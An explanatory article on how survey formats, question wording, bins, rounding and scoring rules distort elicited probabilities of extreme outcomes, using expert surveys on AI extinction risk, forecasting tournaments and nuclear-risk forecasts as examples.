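The probabilities of the likely outcomes barely change in relative terms, but the reported probability of growth above 15% is almost five times what the economist believes. A reader who sees only the 4.8% might conclude that economists take explosive growth seriously. If the team had split the lowest category instead, the reported probability of growth above 5% would have fallen to 8.8%, giving the opposite impression.

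In Fox and Clemen's experiments, partition dependence was weaker among people who knew more about a subject, but even leading specialists in decision analysis showed it. They also found that reminders and ambiguous category names could not fully explain it. This makes sense for numerical ranges, since splitting "above 5%" at 15% doesn't tell an economist about any new route to rapid growth. Support theory therefore gives little reason to expect the total probability of growth above 5% to rise, but partition dependence does.

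### Bins in economic surveys

Economists have studied this problem with *density forecasts*, in which respondents divide 100% among ranges (bins) of a quantity such as inflation. A widely used scale for households has ten bins, five for rising prices and five for falling, with an open bin at each end for changes of 12% or more. A respondent who put 10% in each bin would be forecasting a 50% chance of falling prices and an average inflation rate of zero, which few consumers would expect.

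In *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (2023), Becker, Duersch and Eife report two large experiments in which they asked the same question with different bins. Forecasts shifted when they shifted the scale, and became narrower or wider when they compressed or expanded it. Average expected inflation, individual uncertainty and disagreement between respondents could each change by several percentage points. This could happen if respondents gave each bin an equal share of the probability, or if they took the scale as a hint about which inflation rates were plausible.

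Fixed bins can also fail when conditions change. Becker, Duersch, Eife and Glas found that German households put a lot of probability into the highest, open-ended bin when inflation was high. Analysts couldn't tell whether these households expected 13% or 30%, and averages computed from the bins diverged from the single figures that respondents also gave. Adding more bins for high inflation made the two more consistent. But the extra bins probably also pushed answers further towards high inflation, so a team that adds detail at one end has to weigh that bias against the error from leaving the bin open-ended.

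Some changes of this kind have little effect. Delavande, Giné and McKenzie (2011) asked boat owners in India to forecast their catches by distributing beans among ranges drawn on paper. They varied the number of beans, how the ranges were chosen and the order of the questions. The answers changed very little, though a larger number of fixed ranges made them more accurate. Boat owners know a great deal about catching fish, so this agrees with Fox and Clemen's finding that knowledge weakens the effect. The result may not carry over to AI researchers, who have no comparable experience of extinction or explosive growth.

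In other surveys, respondents choose one bin instead of dividing 100% among them, and someone without a firm opinion may choose the middle one. ESPAI asked how likely it is that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was the middle of five ranges, 41–60%, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability of explosive technological improvement within 2 and 30 years of HLMI, this time letting respondents give any number. The medians were 20% and 80%. Linear interpolation gives about 26% after five years, well below the middle range in the first question. The comparison is rough, because the first question asks whether an argument is "broadly correct" and because progress could speed up mostly in the early years. Still, the median answer to the first question stayed on the middle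 option for seven years, which could mean that many respondents don't know.

### Three ways to reach the tail

A team interested in an extreme value of some quantity can ask for its probability directly, use bins, or ask for percentiles. For a 90th percentile, respondents name the value they think the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. For a 10th percentile, they name the value they think it has a 10% chance of falling below.

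| Method | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "How likely is growth above 15%?" | Can record a belief of 1% | Draws attention to one outcome |
| Bins | "Divide 100% among these five ranges" | The answers add up to 100% | The answers depend on the ranges |
| Percentiles | "What growth rate has a 10% chance of being exceeded?" | Suggests no particular value | Shows little about rarer outcomes |

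Asking for percentiles avoids pulling experts towards a named outcome, but people usually place percentiles too close together. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) found that people were much more overconfident when they produced a range themselves than when they judged the probability of a range they were given. Direct questions may therefore overstate the probability of extreme outcomes, while percentiles may understate it, so agreement between the two methods is more reassuring than agreement between two direct questions.

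Two economists may also give the same 90th percentile, such as 5% growth, but disagree about more extreme outcomes. One may consider growth above 15% impossible, while the other gives it a 4% chance. A survey could detect this difference by asking for percentiles first and then for the probability of growth above 15%. It could also test whether naming an outcome changes the probability economists give it, by asking a random half of them how likely growth is to exceed the value they gave as their 90th percentile. The answer consistent with that percentile is 10%, so a typical answer of 20% would suggest that the direct question had raised the reported probability.

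Extinction either happens or does not, so it has no percentiles. A team could instead ask for the 10th percentile of the world's population in 2100. Anyone who gives extinction by then more than a 10% chance should answer zero. If many respondents give extinction a 15% chance but put the 10th percentile at six billion people, they either answered one of the questions carelessly or did not consider the two together.

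### ESPAI's three extinction questions

ESPAI asks about extinction directly, in three randomly assigned versions. The general version asks how likely respondents think it is that "future AI advances" will wipe out humanity or disempower it in a way that is about as severe and lasting. The second version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general version.

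| Version | 2022: n, mean, median | 2023: n, mean, median | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 149, 15.7%, 5% | 1,321, 16.2%, 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 162, 20.5%, 10% | 661, 19.4%, 10% | 51% |
| General, with a 100-year deadline | Not asked | 655, 14.4%, 5% | 41% |

For the 2024 round, Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general version. It reports the other two versions only as part of a combined result. Across the 1,489 respondents in that result, the mean was 18.2%, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Readers can easily mistake these combined figures for answers to one question. The Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, gives the same number of respondents, a mean of 18% and a median of 10%, but does not mention the different wordings.

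The doubled median in the general version suggests a much larger change of opinion than the mean, which rose by only about two points. In 2023, 47% of respondents to this version already gave 10% or more. Most people choose round numbers, and few answers fall between 5% and 10%, so a small group moving from 5% to 10% was enough to double the median.

Adding a cause or a deadline to a question about human extinction should never raise the probability an expert gives. For example, a question about extinction caused by AI advances includes cases where humans die out because they lose control of AI systems, but it also includes other routes, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus. Its answer should therefore be at least as high as the answer to a question only about loss of control.

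Answers were lower with the deadline, as they should be. The mean was 1.8 points lower than in the general version, which could be chance, and the share who gave at least 10% was six points lower, which is harder to attribute to chance (*p* ≈ .01, calculated from the published figures). Still, the mean with the deadline was 89% of the mean without it. On average, respondents seem to place most of the risk within this century or early in the next, which is consistent with their forecast of an even chance of HLMI by 2047.

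In 2023, the version that named loss of control as the cause had a mean 3.2 points higher than the general version and a median twice as high. Given the published standard deviations, random assignment alone would produce a gap this large in less than 1% of cases. The 2022 gap was 4.8 points in the same direction, but it could more easily have been chance because only about 150 people answered each version. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the three versions as "mostly consistent". That description is fair for readers who want to know whether researchers consider the risk negligible, but less so for those who need to distinguish 5% from 10%.

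Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found the same pattern in an older experiment. They asked some students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and others for the probability of an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. The typical answer was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake. A cause makes it easier to imagine how the disaster would happen. Support theory permits this result because its formula does not require a part to have less support than the whole.

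ESPAI respondents may also have misread the question. "What probability do you put on human inability to control" AI systems causing extinction could be read as asking them to assume that humans have lost control and judge how likely extinction would then be. A researcher who gives loss of control a 40% chance, and extinction a 25% chance if that happens, should answer 10%, but on this reading she would answer 25%. A survey team could separate the two explanations by asking one random group for both probabilities and multiplying them, though asking in two steps might itself affect the answers.

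If respondents did understand the question, the mention of control may have reminded them of a real danger they would otherwise have overlooked, or it may have made one scenario so vivid that they overestimated its probability.

### Extinction or disempowerment

All three versions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, although people could survive for a very long time without any power over their future. The wording is a minor example of unpacking. Readers can't tell from the answers how much of the probability belongs to each outcome.

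The XPT asked about extinction alone. According to Grace and colleagues, the XPT's AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 0.38%. ESPAI's question with a deadline also included disempowerment, and its median was 5%. Including disempowerment may account for part of the difference between 3% and 5%, but the XPT also had a shorter deadline, different experts and months of discussion. The difference may also not be real, because the 95% confidence interval for the XPT's AI experts runs from 0.49% to 10%.

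In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a December 2024 survey whose date and results match ESPAI's. He concludes that researchers cannot agree on anything, which leaves non-experts without a consensus to trust. Some of this disagreement may come from researchers interpreting the question differently. One may have answered about extinction, and another about people losing political power to machines. A reader of Hanania's article adds that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Their low answers would then not be an argument against regulation.

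### The same outcome as one of five categories

Every ESPAI respondent in 2023 also answered a question that assumes HLMI exists and divides its long-run impact into five categories: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. The last category gives human extinction as an example. Respondents assigned it a mean probability of 9% and a median of 5%, and 38% of them gave it at least 10%.

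This category should arguably get a higher probability than the general extinction question, because it assumes that HLMI has arrived and covers any extremely bad outcome. Instead, its mean was 7.2 points lower. Partition dependence would produce a gap in this direction, because it pulls answers towards 50% on a direct question with two possible outcomes and towards 20% on a question with five categories.

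The size of the gap is harder to explain this way. To produce means of 16.2% and 9%, the formula from the growth example needs a *λ* of 0.24 and a true average belief of about 5.5%. If every respondent were pulled that strongly, nobody could answer the direct question with less than 12%, but half answered 5% or less. So at most a minority of respondents were strongly affected, such as people who wrote 50% because they had no idea.

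The 2022 results are also a problem for this explanation. The mean for the extremely bad category was 14%, only 1.7 points below the mean for the general extinction question. If the format had a constant effect, the gap should have been similar in both years. The 2022 sample was small, so chance could have affected the gap considerably, but probably not enough to hide a gap of seven points.

The difference may instead come from what the categories mean. A researcher who expects benevolent machines to take over all decisions could count this as disempowerment in one question and as "on balance good" in the other. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents who chose "extremely bad" were mostly thinking of extinction or similar disempowerment, because the answers to the two questions are close. The medians support this more than the means do.

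### A Harvard audience and seven bins

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a book talk at Harvard University a version of ESPAI's general question. Soares gave the talk, in which he argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated and raised counterarguments.

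Instead of giving a free answer, respondents chose from seven bins: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Before the talk, the median answer was the 40–60% bin. Coding each answer as the midpoint of its bin gives a mean of 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023.

The bins could have contributed to this. The middle option is labelled "roughly a coin flip", which suits someone without an opinion. Only two of the seven bins cover probabilities below 20%, where most ESPAI answers lie, so an attendee might infer that a sensible person would choose something higher. Coding by midpoints also raises low answers, because a belief of 1% becomes 2.5% and one of 6% becomes 12.5%. This effect is small, since answers of 0, 1, 6, 10, 15 and 64% have a mean of 16% before coding and about 19% after.

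However, nobody can isolate the effect of the bins, because almost everything else differed. The attendees were not a sample of AI researchers, they answered more than two years later, and they had chosen to attend an evening talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and the results cover the 89 who completed the survey both before and after.

Kestin and Soares also added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", which changes the event being forecast. Suppose a respondent gives AI companies an even chance of remaining unimpeded, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if they do and 4% if governments intervene. Her answer should be 12% to ESPAI's question and 20% to Kestin and Soares's. The instruction removes the ambiguity that Hanania's reader pointed out, but it makes the results harder to compare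 with ESPAI's. Kestin and Soares list all these differences and do not claim to have measured the effect of the bins.

After the event, the median rose to the 60–80% bin and the mean to 56.9%. This change cannot show how the bins affected answers, because both questionnaires used them. Giving a random half of the audience a blank field instead would have been a better test. With the 129 people who answered before the talk, and answers about as spread out as in ESPAI, this test could have reliably detected a difference of around 12 points between the two groups.

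### Asking language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models ESPAI's general question in November 2026. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, that range was 0% to 70%.

Such close agreement is less impressive among language models than it would be among people who had worked on the question separately, because the models learn from overlapping collections of text that probably include ESPAI's results and articles about them. Kauk found references to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of the models' explanations, and concluded that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The answers are therefore evidence of what people have written about the risk rather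 than of how large it is.

Few of the models could have copied the 10% median from ESPAI's 2024 round, because AI Impacts published it only in September 2026 and half of the models came out before 5 March of that year. The models may have learned older figures, such as the 2023 median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, and many other estimates. More expensive models gave somewhat higher probabilities, about 13% at the top of the price range and 7% at the bottom. Kauk treats price as a rough sign of ability, but the more expensive models may have been trained differently, so this pattern does not show that better models understand the danger better.

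The prompt that gave the models the ESPAI question also asked them to choose the most likely cause of a catastrophe from four options: malicious use, competition, organisational failure and loss of control. Each option had a description with examples. This is unpacking, since a model processes the entire prompt before it answers. Support theory is about people, but a language model trained on human writing might react in a similar way. Kauk recommends varying the wording in future studies. A simple start would be to leave out the list of causes for a random half of the requests.

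### Effects on later questions

A question about an extreme outcome may affect later answers. Someone who has just estimated the chance of extinction might give higher probabilities to other disasters because catastrophe is on her mind, or lower ones because an economic crisis seems mild by comparison. Some people will adjust later answers to match the number they have already given.

Question order can matter a great deal in opinion polls. In a 1948 experiment, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. When this question came first, 36% agreed, compared with 73% when it followed a question about letting American journalists report from communist countries. The earlier question had reminded people to be fair. Delavande and colleagues' experiment with boat owners suggests that order matters less when people estimate quantities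 they know well. Order probably matters more for a question about extinction, as it did in the poll, since few respondents have a settled number in mind.

The Harvard survey may contain such an effect. Immediately after estimating the probability of extinction and rating their confidence in that estimate, attendees read the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters supported the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Thinking about extinction just before may have made reducing the risk seem more urgent to attendees, but people who had come to hear about the end of humanity would probably have agreed anyway.

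The existing 2023 ESPAI data could provide a better test. Each respondent answered the five-category question and one of three extinction questions, chosen at random. In any questionnaire where the extinction question came first, analysts can compare the five-category answers of the three groups. If people who had just read about loss of control gave "extremely bad" a higher probability than the others did, the wording of the extinction question influenced their later answer. This comparison would miss any influence that all three wordings share.

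To measure the effect of question order, a team has to randomise the order. Half the respondents would answer the extinction question before the timeline questions, and the other half after. With as many participants as ESPAI had in 2023, the comparison could detect an order effect of about two and a half points on the extinction question. The same design would show whether thinking about extinction changes the expected date of HLMI. A team that cannot run the experiment should at least keep the same order in every round and publish it with the results.

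## Recording very small probabilities

A percentage scale is little help to respondents who want to report a probability below 1%. Chances of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million both look like zero on it. But for a disaster that would kill a billion people, the first means 10,000 expected deaths and the second means 10. A government could reasonably spend far more to prevent the disaster if its probability were the higher of the two.

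*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes two opposite errors. People mostly treat very small probabilities as zero, but when asked to think about such an event, they treat its probability as much larger than it is. The post also mentions the argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat the smaller number as the larger one as a precaution. Stan Pinsent, a reader, replied that forecasters probably write 0.001% in place of 0.000001% more often than the reverse, because people rarely think about chances that small. If he is right, the few respondents who report 0.000001% probably intend that number.

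### Rounding near zero

*Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence that people round their answers in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans that asks for the "percent chance" of future events. An answer of 30% can mean exactly 30% from one person and anything between 25% and 35% from another. Rounding does little harm in the middle of the scale, but near zero it can hide most of what a respondent believes.

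| Respondent rounds to | "0%" can stand for | The lowest positive answer can stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 0 to 5% | 5% to 15% |
| Multiples of 5 | 0 to 2.5% | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| Whole numbers | 0 to 0.5% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| One decimal place | 0 to 0.05% | 0.05% to 0.15% |

Someone who answers in whole percentages will round both 1 in 300 and 1 in 300 million to 0%. Other people may avoid 0% because it sounds like "impossible". If they write 1% when they believe 0.01%, they overstate their belief a hundredfold.

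Many people do try to be more precise about unlikely events. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, examined responses to the same survey from 2002 to 2014. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. Each person's rounding habits were fairly stable over the years. Giustinelli and colleagues use these habits to replace each answer with a range. If someone answers every question about her health in multiples of 10, for example, her answer of 10% becomes a range of 5% to 15%. This prevents analysts from reading too much into a number, but it can't reveal whether a 0% meant 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

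Some surveys don't offer small probabilities as answers. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the lowest option in a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", so anyone who believed the probability was 1 in 10,000 had to overstate it a hundredfold. A slider doesn't solve the problem. When respondents in *The informational content of subjective expectations for health service use* used one to report how likely they were to use a dentist, a hospital or other health services within a year, their answers still bunched at 0, 50 and 100% and at multiples of 5 and 10.

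### When 50% means "I don't know"

Rounding changes a small probability by a few points at most, but a respondent who has no idea may give an answer that is much further off. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found far too many answers of exactly 50% in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. In everyday speech, "fifty-fifty" can mean that nobody can say. When they replaced the blank answer field with a scale that listed the possible answers, the surplus disappeared.

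A list of answers can introduce bias, though, through partition dependence. Analysts can instead correct the surplus of 50% answers afterwards, as Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) propose in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* Suppose 1,000 people answer and 90 of them write 50%, but the numbers of answers at nearby percentages suggest that only 30 normally would. The analyst could spread the other 60 over the scale in proportion to everyone else's answers. This has the same effect on the distribution as deleting them, and assumes that people who don't know would, on reflection, answer like those who do.

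Asking respondents what they meant requires no such assumption. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and then to say whether each number was a good estimate or whether they did not know. An expert survey could add the same question after any probability, which would take respondents one more click.

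### Mean and median in skewed answers

A few answers of 50% can dominate the average when nearly everyone else gives a tiny number. Suppose 95 of 100 respondents say 0.1% and five say 50%. The median is 0.1%. The mean is

(95 × 0.1% + 5 × 50%) / 100 = 2.595%,

or about 26 times the median. The five respondents account for 96% of it.

The table shows how the median, the mean and the geometric mean of the odds react to the distortions described above.

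| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 say 0.1%, five say 50% | 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.14% |
| The 95 round up to 1% | 1% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| The 95 round down to 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| The five say "I don't know" instead | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Rounding changes the median tenfold or turns it into zero but barely affects the mean, while removing the five respondents who wrote 50% substantially changes only the mean. The better summary therefore depends on why those five wrote 50%. If they meant "I don't know", the mean is an artefact. If they have studied the danger and the others haven't, the median leaves out the most useful information in the survey. A reader who thinks each of the 100 respondents is equally likely to have the right probability should use the mean, 2.6%, because a 5% chance that the risk is 50% is itself a serious risk.

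### The experiment with percentages and odds

The largest known design effect in this field comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The respondents were 912 college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Williams, who co-wrote one of the institute's posts on the tournament. They first gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage.

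In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute changed the format. Participants had to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each risk. To help them, the page listed ten events with their odds. One was a coin landing tails (1 in 2), another was dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000), and a third was a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The medians were:

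| Event by 2100 | Percentage format | Odds format | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People from one sample answered in both formats, always in the same order, so this was not a split-ballot experiment. Someone who had answered 5% could have repeated that answer by writing 20, meaning 1 in 20. The typical respondent can't have done so, which suggests that few had a number in mind that they wanted to defend. Some people may have dropped out between the two surveys, but this could hardly have changed the median by a factor of 750,000.

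Changing the response format affected the size of the estimates much more than the ratio between them. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. People who cannot say whether the risk is 1 in 20 or 1 in 15 million may still have a fairly stable opinion about how much of it comes from AI.

### Whether odds remove a bias or add an anchor

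The institute changed the notation and added the reference events at the same time, so the result cannot show which change lowered the answers. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about this. One argued that people know percentages from events with chances between 5% and 95%, such as election results, and odds from lotteries, so someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" would write 1% as a percentage but 1 in a million as odds. Another suspected that the reference events lowered the answers, because several of them may have made tiny probabilities look normal.

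The second reader proposed a test to separate the effect of the notation from that of the examples. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the probabilities of rare events, such as death by lightning (0.0003%). The other would answer in odds after seeing those of more common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or death in a car accident (1 in 100). The second group should give much lower probabilities if the notation matters more, and the first group should if the examples matter more.

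Whatever the cause, both medians are open to doubt. The percentage answers show the same rounding and surplus of 50s that researchers have found elsewhere. The median of 1 in 15 million is also hard to believe. If the yearly risk were constant, it would imply that humanity could expect to survive for more than a billion years, about a thousand times as long as a typical mammal species. The odds format also makes it easy to give too low a probability, because writing a billion instead of a million takes only three more zeros. Many participants may have chosen a large number to express "very unlikely" without working out what it implied.

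Averaging the two formats, as ESPAI does with dates and probabilities, would not be a useful hedge here. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, so including the odds answer does little more than halve the other one. The geometric average is about 1 in 17,000, so the choice of average changes the result by a factor of more than 400.

### Whether experts would react in the same way

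The institute asked the tournament's own participants for probabilities only as percentages. The employee who expected experts to be less affected by the format said the size of its effect on the public had surprised the team. The employee also expected a smaller effect on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. The reader who replied that a smaller effect can still be large gave a hypothetical example in which using odds lowers the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. On AI-caused extinction, the superforecasters' median would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The experts' median, which was about eight times the superforecasters' in percentages, would then be slightly lower than theirs.

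These figures are hypothetical, and the tournament's results give some reason to think that superforecasters cope better with a percentage scale. Their median forecast was 0.074% for extinction through nuclear war and 0.01% for extinction through engineered pathogens, so many of them did use the range below 1%. But some answered exactly 0%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts 31 such answers among more than 600 forecasts on four of the extinction questions, 25 of them from superforecasters. The forecasters who answered 0% probably meant that the risk was extremely small, since hardly anyone can be certain that humanity will survive the century.

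*False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a defence of research on superforecasting, concedes that it is unclear how much the methods of that research improve judgments of rare, high-impact events. Morris describes two ways the institute planned to find out. Researchers can check whether a forecaster's tiny probabilities contradict one another, such as giving a nuclear war that kills everyone a higher chance than extinction from any cause. They can also build simulated worlds in which they know the true probabilities. If a simulated reactor melts down in 1 of 50,000 runs, they can compare that rate with the estimate of a forecaster who has studied the reactor's design. Neither test requires waiting for a catastrophe, but skill in a simulation may not carry over to the real world, where nobody has specified the rules.

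### A survey on nuclear catastrophe

A later survey by the institute and Open Nuclear Network shows how a questionnaire can obtain small probabilities without asking anyone to write one. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk* reports interviews and surveys in which 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, a hundred years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* defines the catastrophe as an event that causes more than 10 million deaths and adds a figure for the general public. The experts' overall estimate was 5%, the superforecasters' 1% and the public's 10%.

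The question, as Open Nuclear Network gives it, asks for "your estimated probability" and offers neither odds nor reference events. However, it covers about 20 years, which makes the probabilities large enough to report in whole percentages. Spread evenly over that period, the three estimates come to roughly 0.26%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year. If the survey had asked about the next twelve months, respondents who round to whole numbers would have written 0% or 1% in all three groups. But nobody knows whether respondents scale their answers correctly with the length of the period.

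The experts also estimated where a catastrophe would start if one occurred. They gave Russia and NATO 26%, the Korean Peninsula 20%, India and Pakistan 19%, Israel and Iran 14%, and China and the United States 13%. Multiplying these shares by the overall 5% gives 1.3% for a catastrophe between Russia and NATO and 0.65% for one between China and the United States. These products are rough because they combine group estimates. The shares may also be too equal, because partition dependence would move them towards an even split of 17% for each of the five named regions and the remainder.

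Questions about policies worked similarly. The median expert thought a secure crisis communication network among all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster said 15%. If a superforecaster put the risk at 1%, a 15% reduction would lower it to 0.85%. Someone answering in whole numbers would have written 1% both with and without the network, so the survey would have recorded no benefit.

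### Why short-run scoring barely rewards a better tail forecast

Even respondents who can express a tiny probability need a reason to work it out, and the usual payment for accuracy gives them little. From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored the tournaments described in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*. Organisers scored forecasts with a squared-error penalty called the Brier score. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 0.01² = 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% receives 0.0001² = 0.00000001, a difference of about 0.0001. If the organisers paid $100 for a perfect score and nothing for a penalty of 1, the 0.01% forecast would earn about one cent more.

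The alternative is a *logarithmic score*, with a penalty of −ln(*r*), where *r* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Both rules reward honesty, but they weight small probabilities very differently. The table shows how much a wrong statement adds to the average penalty:

| True probability | Stated probability | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
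| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

Under squared error, reporting a 1% risk as 0.01% adds about a hundredth as much to the expected penalty as reporting 40% for a fair coin toss. Under the logarithmic score, it adds more than the coin toss error does. But the logarithmic score gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty if the event happens, so organisers have to forbid zero or cap the penalty.

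No scoring rule can test very small probabilities with only a few questions. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them happened, so it takes about 300 questions to tell whether a forecaster who said 0.01% was right or should have said 1%. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's review of the XPT, was based on 38 outcomes.

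Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want tournaments to score forecasters on how well they predict the median forecast of another team of top forecasters. That median is available within days, and organisers could base the penalty on the ratio between the forecast and the median, so that 1% would count as far from 0.01%. This scoring rewards effort, but it doesn't correct inflation caused by the question format. If both teams answer in percentages and that format inflates their answers, each will earn a high score by predicting the other's inflated median.

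### Options for the questionnaire

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock ask for response options that let people express fine distinctions far below 1%, and for practice with such judgments beforehand. Odds allow such distinctions, but the experiment with the public suggests that a survey should not rely on them alone. A team that shows respondents reference events could draw each person's set at random from a longer list. If people who see rarer events give lower probabilities, the team can measure this anchoring effect and report it.

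A logarithmic scale gives small probabilities as much room as large ones, since the step from 1% to 0.1% is as long as the step from 10% to 1%. But experts can take its endpoints as a hint about the expected answer. The midpoint is about 1 in 140 on a scale from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10,000, and about 1 in 300,000 on a scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion. Pinsent suggested asking for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, for example) and then for a number within it. This takes more time but makes it hard to add or drop a zero by accident.

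Respondents can also compare two risks instead of giving numbers, an approach Morris takes from research on perception. Suppose a respondent thinks extinction by 2100 is more likely than a given person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) but less likely than ten coin tosses in a row landing heads (1 in 1,024). These two quick judgments place her estimate between those odds, and a few more would narrow it. The first comparison may act as an anchor, so it should also be chosen at random. Comparing the risks being estimated with each other is a useful check on the answers. If a respondent gives all biological risks 1% and natural pandemics 0.8%, the survey can show her that this makes natural pandemics four fifths of the biological risk and ask whether she agrees, as Pinsent proposed.

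Verbal labels work less well than numbers. For *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (1999), van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues needed around a thousand probabilities from two cancer specialists. When given a bare line from 0 to 1, the specialists were tempted to space their marks so that they looked good, and they struggled to picture a hundred patients with a rare combination of symptoms. A scale with both numbers and words worked well, at 150 to 200 answers an hour. But the specialists took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, because oncologists avoid the word "impossible" with patients. People in preliminary studies had placed "improbable" at about 15%, so a survey without the numbers would have recorded the wrong probability.

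Whichever format a team chooses, it can publish all the answers. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, charts the answers from a 2005 survey that asked public health and technology experts whether the H5N1 bird flu virus would start to spread efficiently between people within three years. A chart of very small probabilities needs a logarithmic axis and separate bars for 0% and 50%, the two answers that respondents are least likely to mean literally. When the answers are as lopsided as in the earlier example, a sentence such as "95 respondents said 0.1% and five said 50%" is enough.

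## Recording and using self-rated expertise

If 95 respondents put the risk of a disaster at 0.1% and five put it at 50%, a reader will want to know whether the five know more than the others. Many surveys therefore ask respondents how expert they are, and some teams use the answers to decide whose forecasts count. But as with any other survey question, the wording can shift the answers, and a high self-rating may be only weak evidence that someone's forecasts are accurate.

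### Four things that "expert" can mean

*Self-rated expertise* is a respondent's own statement of how much they know about the subject of a question. It takes little effort to collect, and readers easily confuse it with credentials, time spent thinking about the question, or measured accuracy. Credentials are degrees, jobs and publications, which other people can check. Measured accuracy is a person's record on earlier forecasts.

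People who are experts in a field haven't always thought much about the forecasting question, and people who have thought about it a lot aren't always experts. A professor of robotics may have published for twenty years without ever asking herself when machines will be able to do all human work, while a retired teacher may have been reading about little besides that question since 2022. We can't tell from their backgrounds whose forecast is better.

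Everyone surveyed in ESPAI had recently published at a leading AI venue. But Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3% about its social impacts. Headlines about what "AI experts" expect therefore mostly describe the views of people who know the technology well but have given the question limited thought.

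Self-ratings also do not always match credentials. In one forecasting experiment with 280 academics and policy researchers, those who called themselves familiar with the subject were spread fairly evenly across professors, postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and other staff. Either job titles are a poor guide to knowledge of a narrow subject, or professors hold themselves to a higher standard than students do.

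### How a rating changes the result

A survey team can use self-rated expertise to decide whom to admit, whom to call an expert in the report, or how much weight to give each answer. In the following example, 100 public health specialists estimate the chance of a new pandemic within five years. The answers are invented, but the number of people at each rating roughly follows the distribution that *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) reports for a large forecasting tournament.

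| Self-rating | Respondents | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all expert) | 25 | 4% |
| 2 | 31 | 5% |
| 3 | 34 | 8% |
| 4 | 8 | 20% |
| 5 (extremely expert) | 2 | 40% |

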